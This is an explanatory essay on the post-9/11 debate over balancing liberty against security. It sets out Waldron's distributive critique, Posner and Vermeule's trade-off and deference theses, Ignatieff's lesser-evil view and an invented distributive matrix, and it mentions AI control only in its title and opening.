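# Balancing Liberty Against Security: The Distributive Critique and Its Application to Concentrated Control of AI

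## What is weighed when liberty is balanced against security

People who argue about police powers, surveillance or detention often say that a society has to balance liberty against security, and ask how much of one it should give up to get more of the other. The argument is old and tends to return whenever a new danger appears. Most of the literature grew out of the response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. Recently, people have begun to apply the argument to advanced artificial intelligence, where some proposals would let a few companies or governments decide who may build and use the most capable systems.

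Within two days of the September 11 attacks, Michael Ignatieff, a human-rights scholar then at Harvard, wrote in the Financial Times that America must ask itself "what balance it should keep between liberty and security". Deborah Pearlstein, a human-rights lawyer writing in The American Prospect (2004), reported that leaders of both parties in Congress said much the same. The Republican Trent Lott held that a country at war treats civil liberties differently, and the Democrat Dick Gephardt warned that Americans would not keep all the openness they had had. The journalist Stuart Taylor, in *Rights, Liberties, and Security*, wanted Congress to reassess the civil liberties rules systematically, because he thought the country could limit casualties only by finding and locking up terrorists before they struck. The legal scholar Stuart Macdonald recounts in *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism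 Policy* (2009) that a British government review of 2006 concluded that the criminal justice system leaned too far towards liberty.

Opponents of the new measures used the same vocabulary. Russell Feingold, the only senator to vote against the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened police and surveillance powers a few weeks after the attacks, complained that the administration had failed to "get the balance right". In *Against a Crude Balance*, a Brookings Institution study, Benjamin Wittes (2011) collects many such statements and notices that they mix two claims, either of which a person can hold without the other. The first is that liberty and security are in tension, so that a gain in one reduces the other, and the second is that a good government ought to find the right proportion between them.

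### The picture of a scale

In the balance metaphor, liberty and security are two weights on a scale, so more of one means less of the other. The metaphor is easy to use, but it relies on several unstated assumptions.

Balancing liberty against security requires treating each as a single quantity and having a common measure for both. The writer Julian Sanchez (2011) doubts that people who talk of balancing have a clear idea what that measure is, and compares them to the economist in the old joke who solves a problem by assuming a can opener. An economist could propose welfare as the measure, but the metaphor of balancing doesn't show how to estimate how much welfare a person loses when agents may read her medical records, or how much she gains from a slightly lower chance of dying in a bombing.

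The image of a balance also implies that whoever gives up liberty gains the security. That is true of a cyclist who puts on a helmet, who gives up some comfort and gets the protection herself. But a government that detains foreign nationals without trial takes liberty from the detainees and, if the measure works at all, gives safety mostly to other people. David Cole, a law professor at Georgetown University, made this point in the title of an essay at the end of 2002, "Their Liberties, Our Security". The New York Review of Books later credited him with rejecting, very early on, the idea that everyone was giving up some freedom to make everyone safer.

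Finally, the image of a balance implies that a loss of liberty produces a gain in security. Pearlstein's best counterexample is the case of Zacarias Moussaoui, a terrorist suspect whose computer FBI agents in Minneapolis failed to search before the September 11 attacks. The Constitution would have allowed the search, but the agents misunderstood what "probable cause" meant and did not realise that they could have obtained an ordinary warrant. Looser rules about other people's records would not have corrected that mistake. Pearlstein argues only that a loss on one side does not by itself produce a gain on the other, not that liberty and security never conflict.

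A real scale can be balanced by adding to one pan without taking anything from the other. Macdonald shows why this matters with an arithmetic example. Suppose one pan holds twelve units of liberty and the other twelve units of security, and each unit is worth one unit of welfare. After an attack, people need more security to reach the same welfare as before, so he counts each unit of security as worth only half a unit of welfare. The security pan now holds six units of welfare and the liberty pan still holds twelve. A government can level them by trading four units of liberty for four of security, which leaves eight units of welfare on each side. (Total welfare drops from eighteen to sixteen, so in this example the trade makes people worse off.) But it can also add twelve units of security and leave liberty alone, which gives twelve units of welfare on each side. Or it can increase both goods,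 to twenty-eight units of security and fourteen of liberty, which gives fourteen units of welfare on each side.

By the same arithmetic, a government could level the scale by destroying six units of liberty and gaining no security in return. Macdonald concludes that the image of a scale is useless for analysis, which is hard to disagree with, since leveling a scale is a different goal from making a population free and safe. His numbers are invented, so they don't show how often real governments can add security without reducing liberty. The claim that they rarely can needs a separate argument.

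### Liberty and civil liberties

The liberty lost to a security measure depends on how one defines liberty. In *Escaping Hobbes*, the legal scholar Conor Gearty describes meanings ranging from human freedom at its broadest to mere unrestrained movement. The word sometimes suggests being left alone by authority, and sometimes taking part in governing the state.

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes defined liberty narrowly. He held that a man is free if nothing stops him from doing what he has the strength, wit and will to do, and that someone who obeys a law only because he fears punishment still obeys freely. His republican opponents thought that people under a despot are unfree however little he interferes with them, because they must live cautiously and depend on his power.

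The old disagreement between Hobbes's account of liberty and the republican one matters a good deal for powers that officials hold but seldom use. The PATRIOT Act allowed the FBI to look at library and medical records in secret, without first showing a judge that there was reason to suspect the person in particular. A library user whose records no agent ever opens has lost nothing on Hobbes's account, but on the republican account she lost something the day the law took effect, because her privacy now depends on the agents' restraint.

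Civil liberties are only part of liberty. In *Safety and security*, the legal and political philosopher Jeremy Waldron distinguishes liberty in general from the particular liberties that people regard as basic. A speed limit reduces liberty, but hardly anyone would call it a civil liberties problem. Gearty reports that Waldron, in a 2003 essay, found at least four meanings of "civil liberties". People use the term for freedoms of action, such as practising a religion, and also for protections against officials, such as the right to a lawyer or to an early hearing after arrest. Lawyers in Britain long used it mainly for the law on police powers.

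Gearty thinks the looseness is dangerous because it leaves those in power free to act. If a word can mean anything, whoever is in office decides what it means in practice. He points to George W. Bush, who devoted almost all of his 2005 inaugural address to liberty while his administration held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay.

### Security

Philosophers have written far less about security than about liberty. For the longer version of his essay, a 2006 law-review article, Waldron searched the article titles in two leading journals of political philosophy and found seventy containing "liberty" or "freedom" but none containing "security". He asks what it means for people themselves to be secure. He sets aside national security, which concerns the strength of the state and may or may not make ordinary citizens safer.

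Hobbes is an obvious source for a definition of security, since he believed that people set up a sovereign to obtain it, but he barely defines it. In *The Elements of Law* he writes that a man may count himself secure "when he can foresee no violence to be done unto him" which the sovereign's power could not deter. Elsewhere he adds that safety should mean as happy a life as possible, not just survival in any condition. Waldron found little else on what security means.

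The simplest definition of security is what Waldron calls the pure safety conception, on which security means only a low probability of death or injury. A person becomes more secure against terrorism when her chance of being killed or injured in an attack goes down, and a population becomes more secure when this is true of many of its members. If stronger cockpit doors make a hijacking less likely, airline passengers are more secure, regardless of their moods or plans.

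Waldron thinks this account of security is too narrow. People want to stay alive partly so that they can get on with careers, families and schooling, and he thinks they can reasonably expect security to include protection of that way of life. Nobody would call people secure if they escaped attack only by spending much of their time cowering in sealed rooms, even though they would be safe.

Waldron also counts freedom from fear as part of security, separately from safety itself, because fear can stay high while the danger falls. He admits that this raises hard questions. If many Americans in 2006 felt a fear of terrorism that would have been reasonable in Israel at the time, should their government have taken measures fit for Israel to calm them? If nothing would calm them except jailing every young Muslim man in the cities, would that count as a gain in security? Defining security only by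 the odds of death and injury would avoid these questions, but Waldron rejects that move because he thinks nobody should define a concept just to avoid hard questions.

Security also includes assurance, which means being able to count on staying safe. Someone who comes through a year of bombings unhurt by luck turned out to be safe, but during that year she could not make plans that relied on her safety. Waldron takes this idea from the utilitarian philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who argued that owners get little good from property if they cannot count on keeping it.

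These additions complicate the balance more than they may seem to, because they put some protections on both sides of it. Among the routines that people value, Waldron includes legal ones, such as the requirement that police get a warrant for a search and the provision of a lawyer to a suspect. Most people would count those protections as liberties. On his account they are also partly a matter of security, because people rely on them, and a government that suspends them disrupts the way of life it claims to protect. So detention without trial might make a population safer from bombs but less secure in its expectations of the law, in addition to reducing its liberty.

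One could go further and remove the conflict by defining security as the secure enjoyment of one's rights, or as a good that belongs to communities rather than individuals. Ian Loader and Neil Walker lean towards the communal view in an article on policing, where they argue that very aggressive policing might make some people safer but still degrade security as a shared good.

Waldron sees some sense in this redefinition but keeps physical safety at the core of security. He points out that terrorism is deadly and that people who fear it can reasonably think about survival first. Many people also value life and bodily integrity for their own sake, long after they have lost any prospect of enjoyment or independence, and an account of security should fit the values people actually have. The redefinition would also achieve little, because a defender of the trade-off could restate it as a conflict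 between assurance of liberty and assurance of safety. Waldron thinks that ruling out this restatement would be mere wordplay. That seems right, since a city that can prevent a bombing only by holding suspects without charge faces a hard choice whatever it calls the two sides.

### Franklin's line about essential liberty

Opponents of security measures often quote Benjamin Franklin, who wrote that people who would give up "essential Liberty, to purchase a little temporary Safety" deserve neither. They usually take him to mean that citizens should not give up their private freedoms to a powerful state in return for protection. Wittes checked the original source and found that Franklin meant something quite different.

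The line comes from a 1755 letter that Franklin presumably wrote for the Pennsylvania Assembly during the French and Indian War. The Assembly wanted to raise money to defend the frontier, partly by taxing the lands of the Penn family, who ruled the colony from afar. The family's appointed governor kept vetoing the bills on its behalf and accused the Assembly of stalling on defence by insisting on the tax. The Penns later offered cash for the frontier on condition that the Assembly acknowledge it had no power to tax their land.

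Wittes reads "essential liberty" as the right of a legislature to govern itself, and "purchase" as an actual payment. The evidence for the first reading is good. In Teaching American History's *Message of the Pennsylvania Assembly*, dated 25 November 1755 and from the same dispute, the members refuse the governor's amendments to a money bill because accepting them would mean giving up the people's "just Rights as Freeborn Subjects of England". The evidence for the second is weaker, since Wittes himself places the cash offer later in the story. Still, he was fair to say in a WFDD radio interview that the line means something "much closer to the opposite" of what people suppose.

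Franklin was defending the power to tax for defence, so liberty and security were on the same side. Wittes takes this as a sign of how the two goods generally relate, but one quarrel over a colonial legislature cannot show that much, and it doesn't settle any question about wiretaps. The two sides were fighting over who should pay for the frontier's safety and whether the ruling family could avoid paying. Weighing liberty against security leaves out this question of who bears the burden.

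### The positions in the dispute

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend trading liberty against security. Their trade-off thesis holds that once policy is efficient, neither can increase without reducing the other, and they would leave the choice in an emergency to the executive. Waldron's distributive critique is that talk of a single balance hides whose liberty falls and whose security rises. He would replace the scale with a distributive matrix, a table of how much liberty and security each group has before and after a measure. Other critics object that reducing liberty expands state power, which officials may later use for other purposes. Still others reject the balance altogether, including Tamar Meisels, who argues in *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty* (2005) that personal safety is a prerequisite of liberty and so cannot be weighed against it.

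## The case for trading liberty against security

*Terror in the Balance* (Posner and Vermeule, 2007) is the most developed defence of balancing. Most legal writing about the years after September 11 blamed the Bush administration for violating civil liberties, and blamed Congress and the courts for allowing it. Posner and Vermeule agree that Congress and the courts mostly did not intervene, but they think this was right, and that American institutions usually did the same in past emergencies.

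In *Online Symposium*, a debate about their book on the law blog Opinio Juris, Posner and Vermeule (2007) write that rights are not absolute, and that legislators, judges and officials trade them off against other goods every day. Few people would dispute this. A threat of terrorism changes these trade-offs, they argue, so policy should change too. They would let the government use any legal instrument that passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. According to the editors' introduction to *Online Symposium* (Opinio Juris, 2007), they neither endorse nor criticise any particular measure of the Bush administration. They address how to think about such measures and who should choose them.

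### The security–liberty frontier

Suppose a government is choosing among policies, and each policy p produces an amount of security, S(p), and an amount of liberty, L(p). A policy p lies on the security–liberty frontier if no other available policy q has S(q) ≥ S(p) and L(q) ≥ L(p), with at least one strictly greater. If such a q exists, p is wasteful, because the government could switch to q without losing any security or liberty.

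Here are four invented policies for a country that has just suffered a bombing, with invented scores out of ten:

| Policy | Security | Liberty | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ordinary policing, no new powers | 4 | 9 | on the frontier |
| B: searches of suspects' records, each with a judge's warrant | 7 | 7 | on the frontier |
| C: detention without charge for anyone the police suspect | 9 | 3 | on the frontier |
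| D: rounding up foreigners by nationality | 6 | 4 | wasteful |

Policy D is wasteful because B provides more liberty and more security. Choosing among the other three means giving up some of one to get more of the other. Moving from B to C gains two units of security but loses four of liberty, and moving from B to A gains two units of liberty but loses three of security.

The frontier doesn't show which of A, B and C is best. Blackman (2011), in *The Social Cost Frontier*, quotes the frontier's defenders as saying that it "conveys no information about where the optimal tradeoff point lies", which depends on what the people in a society value. Two people can therefore agree on every number in the table and still want different policies. Someone who values a unit of security as much as a unit of liberty would choose B, which totals 14, against 13 for A and 12 for C. Someone who values security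 three times as much would choose C, which totals 30, against 28 for B.

At that second set of values, even the wasteful D beats A, by 22 to 21. So a policy on the frontier need not be better than every policy below the frontier. Being on the frontier means only that no one can increase the policy's liberty or security without reducing the other.

Suppose the government is at D and proposes to move to C. Its ministers can truthfully say that the country would give up one unit of liberty for three of security, which sounds like a good deal. But this trade-off exists only between C and D, and the government could instead move to B, which would raise security by one unit and liberty by three.

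Posner and Vermeule accept that the frontier can move. A new threat can shift it, and so can more spending on security, which gives a country more measures to choose from. They also accept that liberty and security sometimes rise together, because people cannot enjoy liberty without security, and security isn't worth much without liberty.

They expect a good government to be on the frontier already when an emergency strikes, and to move along it as the danger grows or fades. In the passages of the book that Opinio Juris printed, they define a good government as one that makes no systematic cognitive errors, aims at the welfare of the whole polity, and is as willing to restore liberty after an emergency as it was to increase security at the start. Much of the dispute is about whether real governments come close to meeting this demanding standard.

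### The deference thesis

The trade-off thesis leaves open who should choose the point on the frontier. Posner and Vermeule would give that choice to the executive during an emergency. They write that judges should defer "so long as there is any rational basis for the government's position", which they say means almost always in practice.

Posner explains in *Deference to the executive in the United States after September 11* that in normal times the executive cannot simply lock up people who sell a dangerous new drug. The legislature must first outlaw the drug, and the courts must approve each imprisonment. After September 11, the government carried out immigration sweeps, held people without charge, used coercive interrogation and tapped Americans' phones without warrants. Posner says that many of these actions, perhaps all, would have been considered illegal if the government had taken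 them against ordinary criminal suspects the day before the attacks. By his account, the courts still deferred to the executive almost completely for at least the first five to seven years.

He favors deference because of what each institution is good at. The executive can act quickly because it is a hierarchy, it can keep secrets, and it commands people with training and experience in countering threats. Congress and the courts work in the open, and they would lose much of their value if they stopped. Judges therefore know less than the officials whose choices they review. Posner and Vermeule conclude that a judge cannot reliably tell the government's good decisions from its bad ones, and that her intervention is therefore as likely to do harm as good.

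Posner thinks people exaggerate the danger that the executive will abuse this freedom. Presidents want to win elections, and although they can hide how they fight terrorism, they can't hide whether terrorists kill civilians. This is a reasonable point about security, but it leaves out liberty. Voters see bombings but not secret detentions or phone taps, which are also results of the policy. Even on security, voters have only weak evidence, because a quiet year may mean that the policy worked or that nobody attempted an attack.

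The legal scholar Stephen Holmes challenges the idea that acting quickly requires freedom from rules. *In Case of Emergency* (Holmes, 2009) describes two nurses giving his comatose daughter a transfusion. One read the blood type from the bag and the other read it from her chart, then they swapped and read everything aloud again. The check took time that a patient in danger might not have had, but hospitals have learned that staff who skip it sometimes give the wrong blood. Holmes thinks governments in a crisis need rules for the same reason.

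Posner replies that rules suit situations that keep recurring, and that the emergencies that call for deference do not. This seems right about the week after September 11. It's much harder to reconcile with his and Vermeule's claims in the 2007 symposium that the emergency in the broad sense never ends, and that the government would go on spying, detaining and coercively interrogating indefinitely. An agency that has interrogated prisoners for six years is doing something routine, so by Posner's own reasoning it should have rules.

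In *Terror Conflated?*, a 2008 review of the book, the human-rights lawyer Fionnuala Ní Aoláin accepts that some deference is appropriate soon after a catastrophe, but thinks scrutiny should increase as time passes. Posner and Vermeule instead say that a mixture of elections, political competition and limited public oversight protects against misuse, as it does for every other presidential power, and that nobody has offered a serious alternative to a dominant executive.

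Courts have options between full deference and redesigning security policy themselves. Mark Davies, in a review of *Terror in the Balance*, grants that officials mean well and asks only that courts check whether the executive has a reasonable explanation for what it did, as they do when an agency makes a rule. A judge can do that without knowing more about al-Qaeda than the intelligence services. Posner himself admits that the deference thesis has a strong and a weak form, and that people on both sides blur them. Hardly anyone wants courts to apply exactly the same restrictions in an emergency as in normal times, and nobody wants an unconstrained executive.

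*Accommodating emergencies*, an earlier article by Posner and Vermeule, shows that the moderate versions of the "accommodation" and "strict enforcement" views are close. On the accommodation view, constitutional rules relax in an emergency. On the strict enforcement view, the rules stay the same, but they already let the government do more when it has a compelling reason, such as an emergency. Both views permit some measures in wartime that they would forbid in peacetime, but they differ in how readily judges should accept the government's justification for those measures.

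### Do officials panic?

The best-known argument against deference is that frightened people make bad policy. According to this panic theory, officials either panic themselves or give a panicking public what it demands, so they overestimate how much security a new measure will add and underestimate how much liberty it will take away. If so, emergency measures tend to restrict liberty too much, and judges who apply the normal rules would correct some of these mistakes.

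Vermeule (2005), in *Libertarian Panics*, lists the mechanisms that people usually cite to explain panics about security. They include biases in how people judge risk, cascades in which each person adopts a view because others seem to hold it, and the habit of hiding one's doubts to fit in. He thinks these mechanisms can also convince the public that a justified security measure is a grab for power. Such panics are possible, but they would help his side only if they were about as common and as strong as panics about security.

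In the book, he and Posner also argue that fear can improve decisions because it motivates people to overcome inertia. Vermeule returned to this on the fifteenth anniversary of the attacks in *Trading liberty for security*, which distinguishes rationality as freedom from emotion from rationality as responsiveness to new evidence. He says that a government which refuses to adapt because it is afraid of acting out of fear suffers from "phobophobia". He has a point, since a country that learned nothing from September 11 would hardly have been rational. But fear only motivates officials to act. It doesn't help them tell policy B from policy D, and a frightened government might well prefer D because it can start the next morning.

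Their other reply is that nobody is immune to panic, since judges read the same newspapers as ministers, and that insulating any group of decision-makers from it would have too many drawbacks. This overlooks how slowly courts work. Their slowness is a problem when an attack has to be stopped, but it lets them review a measure after the shock has worn off. Ní Aoláin cites *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* among the evidence that American judges did not simply defer, and the Supreme Court decided that case in 2006, almost five years after the September 11 attacks.

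Posner and Vermeule respond in much the same way to the related worries that majorities push the burdens of security onto minorities and that emergency powers outlast the emergency (the ratchet). They call the mechanisms behind all these theories too fragile or speculative to discredit government decisions, and say the same distortions would affect judges anyway.

Their own position rests on the claim, quoted by Davies, that the executive may not always choose the best policy but "does choose accurately on average". They say a decision to infringe civil liberties is no more likely to be wrong than a decision to build a highway. Ní Aoláin replies that they offer no evidence for this, and that experience in many countries suggests the opposite. She adds that officials who have wanted a power for years can see an emergency as a rare chance to get it, which helps to explain how Britain's Prevention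 of Terrorism Act of 1974 and the USA PATRIOT Act appeared within days or weeks. The replies about fear don't answer this argument, because such officials may be calm. Her review is short and leaves most of the evidence to a book she wrote with Oren Gross.

The frontier also creates a problem for the phrase "on average." Over many decisions, a government's errors toward too much security or too much liberty might cancel out, but wasteful choices can't, because no policy lies above the frontier. A government that makes random mistakes of this wasteful kind will on average be below it. Posner and Vermeule's assumption that mistakes are random therefore doesn't support their other assumption, that the government is already on the frontier when the emergency begins.

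### What the trade-off thesis can support

A few years later, Vermeule (2014) addressed objections to the trade-off thesis in *Security and Liberty*, sorting many of them into two kinds. Some critics redefine the terms, so that liberty becomes a part of security or security a part of liberty. Others point out that many actual policies are inefficient, so a government could improve both at once. Vermeule says all of this is consistent with the thesis, because the thesis only describes what happens once policy is efficient. He adds that no one has proposed an alternative that is both well specified and really different, and that the thesis "should be common ground".

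He is right that these objections don't refute it, and it's hard to see what could. Take a policy p on the frontier and any policy q with more security. If q had at least as much liberty as p, then p would not be on the frontier, by definition. So q must have less liberty. This proof uses no facts about terrorism, courts or human behaviour, and would work equally well for the speed and price of cars.

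The thesis has a little content beyond the definition. It assumes that one can rank policies by how much liberty and how much security they provide, and it is interesting only if no single policy is best on both counts, as most people would accept. But none of this is a reason to support a particular measure. Someone who wants detention without charge also has to show that it makes people safer, that no available policy would make them equally safe with less loss of liberty, and that the extra safety is worth the liberty lost. The first two are questions of fact, and Blackman quotes the frontier's defenders as saying that it is "not an empirical claim about security policy".

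The near-certainty of the trade-off thesis does not make the deference thesis more likely. The deference thesis is an empirical claim that depends on how well executives choose and whether judges make things better or worse. *Is the Empirical Irrelevant?* (Opinio Juris, 2007), a contribution to the symposium, argues that someone has to find out whether presidents in practice pursue everyone's welfare and give powers back as readily as they take them. The contributor thought that the Bush administration failed this test and was unsure how many earlier administrations would pass. This is an opinion rather than a study, but it addresses the right question.

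In response to the case for balancing, David Cole points to the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan body that investigated the attacks. It recommended forty-one measures to make the country safer, and Cole says they would restrict liberty little or not at all. If he is right, the United States was well below the frontier when the Commission reported, and could have become a good deal safer before anyone had to give up a right.

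Vermeule could accept all of this and keep his thesis, since the forty-one measures would be moves from below the frontier towards it. But he would have to give up the assumption that the government was on the frontier to begin with. Cole's list shows that a government should look first for measures that don't reduce liberty, but not that they will always be enough. Such a measure may be expensive, so a government may still have to choose between it and a cheaper one that reduces liberty. And once a country has adopted all forty-one, someone can still propose a forty-second that does reduce liberty.

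The blog post *On trading off security and liberty* (2011), which responds to a draft of Vermeule's reply, objects that officials can rarely tell whether they are on the frontier, and that each new measure may move it. The post also argues that the curve may not be as smooth as Vermeule draws it. At some point, such as the start of warrantless surveillance of citizens, a small gain in security might mean giving up a great deal of liberty. The post concludes that people should lean towards keeping the liberties they have. Ignorance alone doesn't justify this, because someone who can't measure the harm of a new power can't measure the danger of refusing it either. The argument is better if one adds the historical claim that lost liberties are harder to recover than delayed powers are to grant.

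### Ignatieff's lesser evil

Two days after the attacks, Michael Ignatieff asked what balance America should keep, and he later gave his own answer in *Democracy and the Lesser Evil*, the opening chapter of his book on the subject. He agrees with Posner and Vermeule that rights do not always trump other considerations, but he denies that necessity always does either, and he places far more conditions on the balance than they do.

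The main philosophical difference is that Ignatieff thinks a justified violation is still a violation. He imagines a suspect who may know about a plot to kill thousands. Interrogators might be justified in questioning him relentlessly, up to the limits of his psychological endurance but without physical force. Ignatieff thinks this could be better than letting thousands die, but would still wrong the man. In a cost-benefit calculation, the harm to the suspect is counted in the total, and if the total is positive there is nothing to regret. Ignatieff wants officials to regret the harm anyway, because he thinks people who stop seeing such acts as evil will commit them more often.

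Ignatieff sets four conditions for choosing a lesser evil. Officials must know that what they are doing is evil, demonstrate that it is necessary, and have tried everything else first. They must also justify themselves in public and submit to the judgment of their fellow citizens. The requirement to try everything else is close to the test for being on the frontier, since a government that meets it has shown that no gentler policy would work. But Ignatieff puts the burden of proof on the government, whereas Posner and Vermeule presume that it has already found an efficient policy.

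He also makes the opposite assumption about first reactions, that they are usually wrong. His evidence is the detention of nearly five thousand foreigners after September 11, mostly single men of Muslim or Arab origin, none of whom, he says, merited a terrorism charge. He therefore sets some fixed limits. The police may hold people for what they have done but never for who they are, and no government may confine or deport anyone in secret proceedings.

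He accepts that leaders have to act fast when lives are in danger, and that citizens have no choice but to trust them for the moment. But he thinks the long-term balance should be decided through what he calls adversarial justification, in which a government defends its measures before a legislature, courts and a free press that may reject them. Governments need this test, he says, because people who answer to nobody else can talk themselves into seeing almost any act as the lesser evil. His example is Medea, who in Euripides' play kills her children and tells herself that she is sparing them a crueller death at the hands of strangers. He doesn't claim that open argument always works. Senator Joseph McCarthy persecuted innocent people in full public view, although open proceedings also brought him down.

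Ignatieff's limits are least firm in the emergencies that would test them most. After another attack on the scale of September 11, he writes, "most bets—and gloves—would be off", and he allows that preemptive detention may be necessary against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. He insists that the duty of public justification would still apply. But that duty does little to constrain the executive if judges accept whatever it tells them, as he admits many do and as Posner and Vermeule recommend.

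He is also franker than they are about who loses liberty. One of the dilemmas he thinks no democracy can escape is that it is sometimes impossible to preserve the majority's liberty without suspending a minority's liberties. A graph with a single axis for liberty cannot show that exchange.

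## The distributive critique: whose liberty, whose security

A driver who puts on a seat belt gives up a little freedom and gets the protection herself. Waldron, reviewing a book by David Cole and Jules Lobel for The New York Review of Books in 2007, compares this trade-off to buying more potatoes and less meat when meat gets expensive. Airport security is slightly more complicated, because a passenger takes off her shoes in case somebody else in the queue has a bomb. But as long as the staff treat everyone alike, each passenger still puts up with a small inconvenience and gets some protection in return.

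If a passenger complains after seeing some Muslim men praying before a flight, and the airline removes the men from the plane, they lose some liberty and other people perhaps gain some security. Waldron calls this "a game of majorities and minorities". He thinks that people who defend detention without trial or abusive interrogation as part of a balance reason as if they were discussing seat belts, when these practices are much closer to the removal of the men from the plane.

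### Waldron's argument

Waldron first made the argument in "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003), which focused mainly on liberty. He wrote that "the real diminution in liberty may affect some people more than others" (quoted in Meisels, *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*), even though people said that "we" had to give up some of "our" liberty. The looser American rules on arrests, wiretaps and investigations already applied more to foreign residents than to citizens, and he expected any further restrictions to fall mostly on Arabs.

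In "Safety and Security", Waldron makes the same point about security. A population is secure only through the security of its members, and there are several ways to define its security in terms of theirs. In the 2006 version, Waldron asks whether the goal should be "the greatest security of the greatest number". Hobbes seems to have thought so, since he wrote that a sovereign does his duty if he provides for as many subjects as possible for as long as possible. His reason was that a sovereign can act only through general laws. Waldron replies that Hobbes never shows this, and it's clearly false of police officers who pick out suspects one at a time. One could instead treat security as a basic right, with a guaranteed minimum for everybody, or as a good that a society has to distribute justly.

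The choice matters because some people gain less security from a measure than others, and a few lose security. On 22 July 2005, police officers at Stockwell station in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, a Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist suspect. Their instructions were meant to make Londoners safer, but they put Menezes in much greater danger. A prisoner whom interrogators beat has likewise lost his security against violent attack as well as his liberty, and that is the kind of security most people have in mind when they ask for it.

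Weighing liberty against security on a scale treats each as a single quantity, but a real measure changes different people's liberty and security by different amounts. Waldron describes what happened after 2001 as a slight loss of liberty for some people, a very considerable loss for others and a total loss for a few, "so that most can be more secure". He therefore prefers the distributive matrix, which requires anyone who proposes a measure to say whose liberty and security will rise and whose will fall.

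His conclusion is fairly modest. He objects to people who defend such changes "insouciantly", as if everyone were giving up a little freedom for a little more safety. He does not deny that a government may need to make the changes, or that it may be able to justify them.

### Our security, their liberties

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a similar argument in "Rights and Terror" (*Derechos y terror* in the Spanish translation), a paper for a New York University colloquium in October 2003. He accepts that it makes sense to talk of a balance when setting speed limits, because drivers can compare the pleasure and convenience of going fast with the danger of accidents and ask what is best for them overall. But almost no American without some connection to Islam ran any risk that the president would declare him an enemy combatant and lock him up for years without contact with the outside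 world. Such detentions set the majority's security against other people's rights. Dworkin concludes that this is a question of moral principle, which the majority can't answer by working out its own interest.

He adds in a footnote that the Bush administration seemed willing to accept almost any harm to suspects for even a slight or speculative gain in Americans' safety, but did not give safety the same priority in its budget. It negotiated large tax cuts, mainly for the well-off, and gave very little to the local services that would have to deal with another attack. Tax policy has many causes, so this is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the people who choose security measures prefer those that burden someone else.

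Cole thinks this preference is common. In a law-review essay, he writes that frightened democracies tend to impose sacrifices on the most vulnerable that the majority would probably refuse if everyone had to share them. If he is right, distribution matters even to someone who cares only about totals. A majority that bears none of the burden of a measure has little reason to ask whether the measure works, and will tend to adopt too many like it. Posner and Vermeule's good government, which aims at the welfare of the whole polity, would not make this mistake, but a government that mostly wants the majority's votes might.

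In *Trading Liberty for Security after September 11*, published by Foreign Policy In Focus, Cole says that Americans had largely avoided the hard choice of which of their own liberties to give up, and had instead sacrificed those of immigrants. Many people thought this was fair, for reasons Cole (2003) summarises in *Their Liberties, Our Security*. They argued that it was not irrational to focus on Arab noncitizens, because all nineteen hijackers were Arab noncitizens and others might be planning to attack. They also argued that citizens are presumed loyal, that citizenship would mean little if it made no difference to how a government treats people, and that war always involves separating a nation from its enemies.

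Cole has three replies. First, the basic rights at stake (political freedom, due process and equal protection) belong to everyone subject to American law, not only to citizens. Second, a double standard reduces the government's legitimacy at home and abroad, which makes the country less safe. Third, it creates precedents that officials can later use against citizens, and Cole cites as evidence that the government had already detained two Americans, Yasser Hamdi and José Padilla, as enemy combatants.

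Only the reply about basic rights is strictly about what the majority owes to noncitizens. The other two appeal to the interests of citizens, and they would fail if a government could confine harsh measures to foreigners without damaging its reputation. The precedent argument also fits awkwardly with Dworkin's claim that most Americans had nothing to fear. The cases of Hamdi and Padilla show that citizenship did not protect everyone, but they don't show that an ordinary citizen was in much danger of the same treatment. The government claimed that the Northern Alliance had captured Hamdi in Afghanistan and handed him to the American army, and that Padilla had met members of al-Qaeda.

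Bertram (2003), in *Dworkin on the "war on terror"*, reports that Dworkin concedes that many of the detainees fit neither the traditional laws of war nor the criminal law, so someone has to think afresh about what justice requires. In his 2006 book *Is Democracy Possible Here?*, quoted at length in the blog post *Ronald Dworkin on the "24 Scenario"* (2007), Dworkin calls the metaphor of balancing rights against security "very misleading" and suggests that Americans should balance their security against their honour instead. He points out that a country that forbids preventive detention and insists on fair trials already accepts a slightly higher risk of crime, and he thinks it should show the same courage towards terrorism.

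The comparison is good, but it proves less than he suggests. Anyone might be falsely accused of an ordinary crime, so a citizen who supports fair trials is partly protecting herself. She has no such motive to support fair trials for people in a category she will never belong to. A country that weighs its security against its honour is comparing two goods that belong to the majority, and it leaves out the prisoner's own liberty.

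### An invented case

An example with invented numbers shows how much an average can hide. Suppose a country has 1,000,000 people, of whom 50,000 belong to a minority. Each year, terrorists kill or injure 20 in every 100,000 people. A new measure would cut this risk to 10 in every 100,000 for everyone, including the minority. But the police enforcing it would make mistakes, all of them about members of the minority. Each year, they would wrongly detain 400 and injure 30 in every 100,000 members.

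Here is the distributive matrix for this measure, with all figures per 100,000 people a year:

| Group | Killed or injured, before | Killed or injured, after | Wrongly detained, before | Wrongly detained, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (950,000) | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Minority (50,000) | 20 | 40 | 0 | 400 |
| Whole population | 20 | 11.5 | 0 | 20 |

Someone who weighs liberty against security would look only at the last row. In a year the country would have 115 people killed or injured instead of 200, and 200 people wrongly detained instead of none. Reasonable people could disagree about whether 85 fewer casualties are worth 200 wrongful detentions.

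But nobody in this country is making that trade, which appears only when the two groups are added together. Members of the majority gain security without losing any liberty, while members of the minority lose liberty and also see their risk of death or injury double, because the police cause 30 injuries while the risk from terrorists falls by only 10.

Suppose the police made the same number of mistakes but spread them evenly over the whole population. They would still wrongly detain 200 people and injure 15. Everyone's risk would be 11.5 for death or injury and 20 for wrongful detention. The last row of the table would not change, so nobody could tell the two policies apart with a scale. Yet under the even policy each person does give up some liberty for some security, much as an airline passenger does.

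The average would also stay favourable if the police injured many more members of the minority. If the risk from terrorists stayed at 10, the average for the whole country would remain below the original 20 until the police were injuring 200 in every 100,000 members of the minority. A member's total risk would then be 210, more than ten times what it was before the measure. A smaller minority would affect the average even less.

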